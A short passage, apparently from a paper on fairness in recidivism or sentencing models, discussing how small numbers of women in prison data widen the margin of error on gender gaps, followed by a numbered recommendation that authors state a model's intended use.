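The test data has 1,760 men with a prison rate of 95% and 240 women with a rate of 81%, so the margin of error on the gap is about 5 percentage points. Doubling the number of men barely changes it, while doubling the number of women reduces it to 3.7 points. The problem can be worse in prison data. Tsvetilova reports that women are 3.6% of prisoners in Bulgaria, so a sample of 1,000 prisoners would include about 36 women.

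5. **Intended use.** Authors should state whether they are comparing algorithms, auditing courts or proposing advice for judges, and avoid claims that belong to another use. Even a name such as Sargent and Weber's "fair" judge could give readers the wrong impression of what a model is for.
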